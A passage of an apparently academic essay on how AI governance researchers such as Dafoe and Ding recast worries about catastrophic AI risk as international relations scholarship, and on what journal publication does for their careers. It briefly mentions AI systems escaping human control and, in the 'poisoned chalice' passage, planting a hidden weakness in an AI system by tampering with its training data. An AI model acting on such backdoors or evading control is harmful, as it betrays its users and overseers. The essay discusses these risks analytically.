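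The agenda also contains early versions of the questions in Ding and Dafoe's articles. Dafoe connected "AI nationalism" to strategic trade theory, and asked how far countries could keep the returns on their investments in AI and what might be learned from electrification and computerisation as partial analogies. He also called the catastrophic risks "negative externalities", the central idea of the later theory of strategic assets. This is good evidence of translation, because Dafoe had published the questions alongside the worry that prompted them more than a year before a draft of either article was public.

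In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on *Lawfare*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made the worry easier for social scientists to take up. They argued that the categories of misuse and accident both draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as a malicious user or a faulty system. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Nobody misused the trains, which ran as planned, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a world war, although historians still disagree about how much it mattered.

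AI could create similar pressure. If better sensors and data analysis let a state track its rival's missile submarines, the rival might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and escalate early in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or being used in the fighting.

Competition can also make AI systems less safe. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian although it had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off emergency braking because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. Better software would not have solved that problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that AI policy needed historians and social scientists as well as engineers.

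An IR scholar can accept all of this without an opinion on superhuman machines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention neither superintelligence nor extinction, though Dafoe had written about both only six months earlier. The drawback of this wider appeal is that "structural" is a broad term. Most disasters involve some mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives, so an analyst can find a structural cause for almost any of them.

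In the 2020 forum post on why people should work on AI governance, Dafoe distinguished three perspectives on AI. The superintelligence perspective concerns one or a few systems far more capable than any human, which could escape control. The "ecology" perspective concerns a great variety of systems that together outdo people, without any single one taking over. In the general-purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane uses could shift military power, increase inequality or undermine nuclear stability. Dafoe considered this last perspective the closest to the outlook of most economists and policy analysts, and argued that people worried about extinction needed it too. He compared the choice to cancer policy, where reducing smoking may do more good than chemotherapy although it acts less directly.

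Dafoe then listed ways in which fairly ordinary technological change could lead or contribute to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. One is a shift in the offense-defense balance, for which he cited Jervis and his own article with Garfinkel. This passage is the best single piece of evidence for translation, because in it Dafoe publicly explained how the article bears on the original concern.

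In an exchange that could have taken place at an IR workshop, a reader challenged another item on the list, that competition makes developers cut corners on safety. The reader argued that competition can make products safer, since buyers often pay extra for safe cars. Dafoe replied that he meant only the part of safety that does not help a developer win, and that a close contest can lead developers to neglect it even when they are themselves in danger.

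Dafoe also compared AI with earlier technologies for audiences beyond academia. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, introduced AI as a general-purpose technology to people who needed little persuading that it was dangerous.

### Drafts and published texts

The three main articles by GovAI members give AI much less room than these community texts do.

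| Text | First mention of AI | Main discussion of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019 article | Last sentence of the abstract | From page 16 of 28 |
| Ding and Dafoe, May 2021 manuscript on strategic assets | Title | Last six of 39 pages |
| Ding and Dafoe, June 2021 manuscript on electricity | Title | Introduction and last four of 35 pages |

None of them deals with loss of control. The two manuscripts by Ding and Dafoe do not mention human extinction or superintelligence. In the manuscript on strategic assets, the phrase "existential threat" appears only in a quotation about "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that American analysts saw as a threat to their country's technological lead.

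The January 2020 abstract of Ding and Dafoe's paper on strategic assets has none of the alarming material that an earlier draft should contain if referees had made them cut it. Its three cases are a 1950s jet engine, the rivalry with Japan and, last, AI. By 2021 they had dropped from the abstract the jet engine and a complaint that people call things "strategic" to advance their own agendas, but they still listed AI last.

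The electricity article changed more between draft and publication, but the changes had little to do with AI. Ding and Dafoe's June 2021 draft already includes the comparison with submarines and the disagreement with Drezner and Horowitz. In its abstract, they mention neither and present the paper as filling a gap, because political scientists had hardly theorised about general-purpose technologies. In the published abstract, they contradict studies predicting that such technologies will narrow military gaps, and use the submarine comparison to check rival explanations. They also strengthened their argument, from claiming that countries that are behind do not inevitably catch up to claiming that the technology can reinforce the leaders' advantage.

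The article also has evidence that the draft lacks, such as the appeals against conscription in Middlesex. One small change concerns AI, which "will plausibly cause" a profound military transformation in the draft's abstract but only "could" in the published one. The clearer opponent, added evidence and more cautious forecast are all revisions that referees at a security journal would be expected to encourage.

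The main adaptation therefore happened before submission, when the authors chose to write about strategic goods and electricity. The race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues is the exception, since its draft was openly about AI. The published version is less explicitly about AI but keeps the disaster that harms both states.

### What drops out

The theory of strategic assets shows how much of an argument can disappear when its vocabulary changes. In the agenda, Dafoe thought AI risks were hard to manage partly because the harm would cross borders and generations. The 2021 formula gives a harm that strikes every country equally a nationalization score of zero, and therefore a strategic level of zero. Ding and Dafoe give ozone as an example.

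An AI system that escaped human control and endangered everyone would get the same score. Ding and Dafoe note that governments may have good reason to care about assets that benefit all countries alike. But an official who relied on the formula to decide what deserved a leader's attention would leave out one of the four catastrophes in Dafoe's agenda.

Ding and Dafoe come closest to AI safety when they sketch a possible fourth logic, the "poisoned chalice". An enemy with access to a country's suppliers might tamper with an AI system's training data, and altering a single example can be enough to plant a hidden weakness. Safety researchers study this problem too, but Ding and Dafoe treat it as sabotage by a rival state and do not discuss systems that go wrong without sabotage.

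The journal article also loses much of the agenda's urgency. The agenda cites a survey in which the median expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two decades. In *Security Studies*, Ding and Dafoe wrote that AI would take decades to spread effectively if it followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. Both statements can be true, because AI could become capable long before it is widely adopted. But someone who read only the journal article would not learn that Dafoe thought the world might need to prepare for a crisis within a year or two.

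It is therefore fair to say that the concern about loss of control was diluted, but not the worries about war and competition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple account on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, although they point out that it conflicts with how people in the field tend to talk. On that account, an article about drone swarms might qualify without mentioning superintelligence. However, a wider label does not help someone who wants to know how to keep control of an advanced system.

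### Affiliations, footnotes and acknowledgments

Readers could easily find out Ding and Dafoe's motives. In their 2021 article, they write that the governance of advanced AI "may be the most important global issue of the 21st century" and cite page 5 of Dafoe's agenda in a footnote. The prediction of superhuman AI is on that page, and the discussion of extinction is two pages later.

The author notes name GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Ding and Dafoe thank Garfinkel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy in their draft on electricity, and the acknowledgments in the 2021 article include more community figures. In its 2018 annual report, GovAI listed the offense-defense manuscript next to a paper on policy for superintelligent AI, and thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare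 the world*, Dafoe said that GovAI had grown out of the Future of Humanity Institute's long-standing work on superintelligence.

Dafoe also took the agenda to IR scholars in person. University of Oxford's *AI Governance* (2018) records that he presented it to the university's IR research colloquium in October 2018, and his *Select Recorded Talks* lists IR seminars at two University of California campuses. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the announcement of a talk at Stanford's international security centre, refers to "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline" for solutions. In the agenda, Dafoe thanked Duncan Snidal, the Oxford professor whom he and Ding especially thanked in 2021, in the same list as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that AI could destroy humanity.

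This kind of disclosure is most informative to readers who already know the network. In the note on their article, Ding and Dafoe identify the sponsor of Ding's fellowship at Stanford but not Open Philanthropy, and they thank Muehlhauser without mentioning his employer. An expert on export controls would probably notice nothing unusual. Referees had even less information because they read anonymous manuscripts.

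Concealment has the least support of the three readings, because Dafoe was open about both his motive and his concern. His 2020 post valued research partly for the authority it gives its authors, which could raise suspicion, but he published it under his own name on a public website. He also stated the concern in a conventional academic book, *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The abstract of its first chapter, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), begins by describing AI as a technology with "extreme potential risks and benefits".

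### A funded epistemic community?

Critics also object that a small, well-funded network has too much influence over how other people think about AI, and openness does not answer this objection. Ahmed and colleagues describe this influence in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They call the network an epistemic community, meaning that it has clear shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They argue that it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They attribute part of its rise to money, including grants from a short-lived programme linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and expect it to remain influential because its members now work across companies, universities and policy organisations.

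Ahmed and colleagues study how the community turns moral convictions into technical solutions and policy advice. The security studies articles could be another example, with a fear of superhuman machines turned into a theory about dynamos. But publishing in IR journals is not among the four activities they analyse, and it differs from those four because the community does not choose the referees. Funding may explain why many people study a question, but that does not show that their answer is wrong. The fear also predates the funding. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on Ahmed and colleagues, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer.

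Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticises the community for avoiding outside review, which is almost the opposite fault. Most of its examples are technical researchers who find journals and conferences too slow and write preprints and forum posts that their friends read first. According to Transformer, shared funders, offices and social lives make it easy to mistake groupthink for truth. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its main funder.

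Researchers who published in security studies journals had to convince specialist reviewers who did not share the network's assumptions, but their articles left out the assumptions that most needed testing. No referee at *Security Studies* had to judge whether people could lose control of a superhuman system, because Ding and Dafoe made no claim about it. Peer review therefore supports their theory of strategic assets, but not the fear that brought Dafoe to the subject.

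### Ordinary questions and newer articles

The view that this was simply IR research fits the authors' careers well. Dafoe came to AI from research on war, and the host of 80,000 Hours also mentioned his earlier work on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change. Horowitz compared AI with electricity in 2018 without any help from GovAI, and Ding has continued to write about technology and safety since leaving the community's organisations. The view explains less well why Dafoe turned to chips and electricity when he did; his reason is in the agenda. But scholars often have personal reasons for asking a question that anyone in their field could have asked, so his motive doesn't rule out the view that the question was ordinary IR research.

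If researchers left catastrophe out of their earlier articles for fear of embarrassment, newer articles should mention it more openly, because the idea has become much more respectable. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered research on existential risk from AI "very fringe". There is little sign of this new openness in the IR journals. Ding and Li's 2026 article on industry associations is about preventing disasters, but its cases are nuclear power, aviation and chemicals. One article is too few to establish a trend, and because review is slow, work from 2026 may reflect decisions made several years earlier.

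Dafoe has remained direct outside the journals. He now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and the biography in his list of talks gives his mission as helping humanity "safely navigate the transition to advanced AI". The difference is probably due less to embarrassment than to the fact that authors still have no case of people permanently losing control of an advanced AI system to show referees.

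## What a peer-reviewed article is worth to a career

A peer-reviewed article can help its author get a job even if it leaves out the author's main worry. A researcher who fears that humans will lose control of advanced AI might sensibly spend two years on the history of electricity if that led to a professorship, which would bring students and perhaps the attention of government officials. Forum posts rarely help their authors get such jobs, even when many people in the AI safety community read them.

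### The argument for journals

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Universities hire and promote political scientists largely for their peer-reviewed research.
2. Peer-reviewed articles show people outside the AI safety community that an author is competent.
3. People with university posts train the next generation of researchers.

An American university usually hires a new professor for about six years and then decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post. Senior scholars elsewhere read the candidate's publications and send the university their opinions. A memo does little for a candidate at this stage, even if it changed a minister's mind.

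The second premise is plausible within limits. An official who cannot judge a theory of military innovation can at least see that specialists with no tie to the author approved it. But if Ding advised a government on testing AI models, the article on electricity would be evidence that he is a careful scholar but would not show that he is right about the tests.

As for the third, a professor chooses what students read and supervises their theses, and a think tank cannot award a doctorate.

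Dafoe made a broader argument in his 2020 forum post, contrasting two models of how research does good. In the product model, the finished work is valuable because it answers a question that somebody needs answered. In the field-building model, people doing research become experts, gain standing and get to know one another, so a government facing a sudden decision can find someone who has already thought about the issue. In his introduction to GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*, Dafoe argued that researchers should acquire "a diverse portfolio of expertise" because they were highly uncertain about the technical and geopolitical nature of the problem.

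On the field-building view, an article about military electricity may be worthwhile even if no official ever reads it, because Ding and Dafoe now know a great deal about how armies adopt technology. This is a weaker argument for publishing in journals than for doing the research, since people can also become experts by writing reports, advising a ministry or working at an AI company, and they may meet more decision-makers that way. Field-building is a reason to choose journals only if peer review makes researchers better experts, or if the people they want to influence trust them more for having passed it.

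### Ding's route to a professorship

Ding's career fits the argument better than anyone else's. His first peer-reviewed article came out in *Security Studies* in 2021. CISAC's *Jeffrey Ding* records that Stanford's AI institute sponsored his postdoctoral fellowship at the university. When George Washington University then hired him, he had one refereed article in print, a doctorate, a well-known report on China and a popular newsletter. His second article did not appear until February 2023. A political science department would probably not have hired him for the newsletter alone, but it is impossible to say how much the article contributed.

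Ding's greatest recognition has come for a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Princeton University Press published in 2024. That same year, *International Studies Quarterly* published his article presenting the same theory and covering the same three industrial revolutions. The book won Georgetown University's 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations published the year before. The judges were Diana Kim, Andrew Bennett and Erik Voeten, according to Chong's *Technology Diffusion, Not Innovation* (2025). Bennett is an authority on drawing conclusions from historical cases, as much of Ding's work does. The bookseller Schweitzer Online also lists an award from a section of the International Studies Association, the main professional body for IR scholars.

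It is not yet clear whether the prizes will help Ding win promotion. GW Today's *GW Professor Wins Lepgold Prize* (2025) lists him as an assistant professor, the usual rank before tenure, in September 2025. (GovAI's report for 2024 lists him as an associate professor, but its next one corrects this.) His record therefore supports the first premise as it applies to hiring, but only a tenure decision can test whether it holds for promotion.

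Ding's experience supports the second premise less strongly. He testified to Congress about Chinese AI in 2019, two years before he had a peer-reviewed article. Helen Toner also testified about Chinese AI that year, and her standing came from CSET and Open Philanthropy, not from journals. Ding's later testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was more closely connected to an article. He lists it under his 2023 article on China's weakness at spreading technology. The article may have given him new material for the commission, but officials in Washington already knew who he was.

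The Lepgold event shows how a professor can reach students. Chong, a Georgetown undergraduate, describes a full room where students, some of them doctoral, asked most of the questions. Ding argued that Chinese models were roughly as capable as American ones, but that the United States led in several key areas because its economy had adopted AI more widely. Many of those students would never have read the Effective Altruism Forum. But the talk was about the spread of technology, so the third premise helps the community only if the community counts that as part of the problem. GovAI evidently does, since it invited Ding to join its board.

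### Careers that did not depend on journals

DeepMind hired Dafoe after he had published in political science journals for a decade. But he had also founded and run the best-known research group on AI governance, which may be why the company wanted him. His move is therefore weak evidence about whether peer-reviewed articles help a career.

Garfinkel's case is similar. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists degrees in physics and in mathematics and philosophy from Yale, followed by an Oxford doctorate in international relations. He had one article in a security studies journal when he became GovAI's acting director in 2021. He had also been with the group since its Yale days, which probably qualified him for the job more than the article did.

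Zwetsloot had his job before his article with Dafoe and Cebul on reputations for resolve came out. GovAI's *Annual Report 2019* lists him among its new doctoral scholars and gives his affiliation as both GovAI and CSET, and the article appeared two years later. He went on to co-found the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also builds the field, but outside the universities, by placing people with technical knowledge in Washington offices.

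Jade Leung has had more direct influence on a government than almost anyone else from GovAI, but she published no article in the journals covered here. Her career is harder to reconcile with the view that the journals matter. In 2019 she became the first person at GovAI to complete a doctorate. Her thesis compared aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography to find out how control over a strategic technology shifts as the technology matures, a subject that would have suited an IR journal well. She worked at OpenAI and then joined the British government. By November 2025 she was the Prime Minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

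Unlike Leung, Lennart Heim had no doctorate when he joined GovAI on a three-month fellowship. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) describes him as having had "limited experience" at the time. He became a research scholar, a one-year visiting post, and then a staff researcher. He specialised in governing AI through the chips it runs on. Within two years policymakers were regularly asking for his advice, and he left to lead a group at RAND. The paper on strategic assets took about as long to go from a draft to an article in *Security Studies*.

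A handful of careers cannot show whether peer-reviewed articles caused these researchers' success. Ding might have got the same job on the strength of his book manuscript, and Heim might have risen further with a doctorate. GovAI chose all these people for their ability, which would have helped them anywhere. A fair test would compare similar researchers whose papers a journal narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, and nobody seems to have done this for AI governance.

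### The fellowship as a substitute

GovAI's fellowship, which began in 2019, includes many more people. Fellows spend three months on a supervised project, attend seminars and meet others in the field.

| Year | Applications | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 250 | 5 |
| 2023 | 670 | 24 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 |

About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Their employers include the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, RAND, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The fellowship lasts three months, which is far too short to get an article through peer review, so few of these employers can have been looking for one.

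The strongest reply to the argument for journals is that policymakers and AI companies hire people who can do the work, and they judge that from a project, a reference or a conversation. In a survey, former GovAI fellows estimated on average that the three-month programme had put their careers a year ahead and increased their future impact by half. Nobody can check the second estimate, and gratitude may have led fellows to exaggerate the first. But even if the real benefits are much smaller, the fellowship still seems a good use of time compared with the three or four years a doctorate takes.

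The fellowship does not replace everything a university does. It is too short to teach someone archival research or formal modelling, and most former fellows without a longer-term job in the field are studying for degrees, holding temporary posts or working in other fields. The programme also draws on people trained at universities. Valerie Belu, its director, has an Oxford doctorate in politics and taught at Oxford and the London School of Economics.

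The events of 2023 are the best evidence for Dafoe's belief that a field should have experts ready in advance. After ChatGPT's release, Britain organised the first global summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models, while the United States and the European Union were writing rules. Governments needed specialists quickly. GovAI, which had spent years preparing for this, as it noted in its report for the period, wrote memos for British officials and lent staff to the responsible department. But most of the people it supplied had come through its own programmes, and none of the work it highlighted in the report appeared in a security studies journal. Dafoe seems to have been right about the need to build a field, but security studies journals played only a small part in building it.

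### What advisers recommend

80,000 Hours used to recommend a more academic route. Its career review *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* suggested graduate study as an early step, with machine learning as the top choice and international relations and strategic studies among the other useful subjects. In the version that mentions GovAI's hiring in December 2021, 80,000 Hours wrote that research posts would typically require the ability to get into a top-ten graduate school.

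80,000 Hours changed its emphasis after ChatGPT. Its *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* notes that the new public interest might have opened up opportunities for policy. *AI policy in the US government*, the organisation's current review of that kind of work, ranks political and relationship-building skills equally with expertise and says that putting ideas into practice is often harder than finding good ones. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the older review included research posts and the newer one is about government. Even so, the current review gives readers little reason to start writing for *Security Studies*.

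Advice on doctorates has been even less encouraging. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, Alex Lawsen argued that many careers do not require a doctorate, and that anyone who starts one without first checking whether they could go straight into the work is probably making a mistake.

Lawsen thinks the decision to start a doctorate should depend little on how soon advanced AI arrives. That is reasonable for someone who can do useful research as a student, but harder to accept for someone whose aim is to become a professor. A student who started at Oxford in October 2026 would finish around 2030 and could not expect tenure at an American university before about 2036. That is early enough if armies and economies take until the 2050s to absorb AI, as Ding and Dafoe suggested they might, but if AI can do most skilled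 mental work by 2030, it is too late to influence the decisions that prompted the plan.

There may also be fewer professorships. In *Don't do a PhD now*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave takes seriously the possibility that a future American administration will rebuild the federal government and need many people with doctorates in international relations, but he doubts that anyone should count on it. He also would not want to repeat his own time in graduate school, partly because in today's job market he would have to give up much of what made it bearable.

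### From draft to print

Publishing in a journal takes time even when it goes well. Ding and Dafoe's article on electricity and AI came out in February 2023, 20 months after their working paper. The journal took only about a year of that. They may have spent the first eight months revising the paper, or another journal may have rejected it. The article on strategic assets took about 17 months to go from working paper to print.

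These delays mostly hurt the authors, because anyone could read the drafts in the meantime. The authors have to return to an old paper, answer referees and find more evidence, and they cannot list the article as published until the process is over. A tenure committee will wait for it, but a researcher on a one-year contract may need another job long before the journal decides.

The effort can also fail to produce a publication. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's paper on the costs of anarchy has apparently never appeared in a journal, and journals may still reject the two manuscripts that Ding is revising.

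Releasing a paper without submitting it to a journal can be very fast. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 others, including Barnhart and Trager, released "Frontier AI Regulation", which argued for safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio cited it in testimony to the Senate on 25 July. Barnhart and Trager knew how to write for IR journals, but on this subject they chose not to wait. If they had submitted the paper to a journal and waited as long as Ding and Dafoe did, it would have appeared in 2024, after the first summit and President Biden's executive order on AI.

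### What GovAI publishes now

Security studies journals now account for a small share of the work GovAI lists. The table leaves out work that GovAI credits only to outside affiliates.

| Period | Publications, reports and working papers | Articles on war or relations between states in political science journals |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 4 |
| January 2023 to March 2024 | 37 | 0 |
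| 2024 | 29 | 0 |
| 2025 | 28 | 0 |

Some papers from early 2024 are on two of these lists. The figures for 2020 include articles that journals had accepted but not yet printed.

The fall is smaller than it looks. Three of the four articles in 2020 were the ones on suffrage, provocation and assurances, which came from Dafoe's earlier research and had nothing to do with AI. GovAI's articles on AI fell only from one a year to none. Even the counts of zero are too low, because the list for 2023 omits *Engines of power*, although Dafoe gave GovAI as one of his affiliations, and the list for 2024 omits the article by MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, although Garfinkel was GovAI's director. It is more likely that GovAI saw these articles as the authors' own scholarship than that whoever compiled the lists forgot them. That would show how far such scholarship had separated from GovAI's programme.

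GovAI still published some of its work in journals. In 2020, six of its 17 publications were journal articles. From January 2023 to March 2024, at least eight of 37 were, so the share fell from about a third to under a quarter. But these journals covered law, economics, democracy and the ethics of AI. Jonas Schuett, for example, wrote about risk management under the EU's AI Act in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* while European governments were still negotiating the law.

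Shorter work grew much faster. GovAI counted four opinion pieces in 2019 and five opinion pieces or blog posts in 2020. For the 15 months from January 2023, it listed ten blog posts, five opinion articles and seven pieces of policy advice, such as responses to American agencies' requests for comment. In 2025 its staff advised AI companies on their safety policies, and Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

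Demand from governments explains much of this. GovAI wrote in 2024 that institutions felt pressure to act but had few concrete proposals to choose from, and it planned to make its findings quicker to grasp. A long article that begins with a gap in the literature doesn't do that. GovAI's move out of Oxford in 2021 must have mattered too, because its researchers no longer worked in a university department that would judge them by their articles. Dafoe, who had co-written all of GovAI's articles in IR journals up to then, had also gone to DeepMind.

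GovAI may return to the subject, since it plans to study how states use AI, including for military purposes. Ding and Garfinkel could both tell its researchers what the editors of a security studies journal would want, but it is unclear whether anyone at GovAI will have a reason to write for one.

Lawyers in the same field have kept closer to academic publishing. LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 30 publications and highlights an article in the *Fordham Law Review* and an Oxford University Press book on AI governance. Students edit most American law reviews, so an article can appear faster than in a political science journal. Judges and government lawyers sometimes read these reviews. The book is by Matthijs Maas, who wrote the 2019 article on arms control as a doctoral student and now works at LawAI, outside any university.
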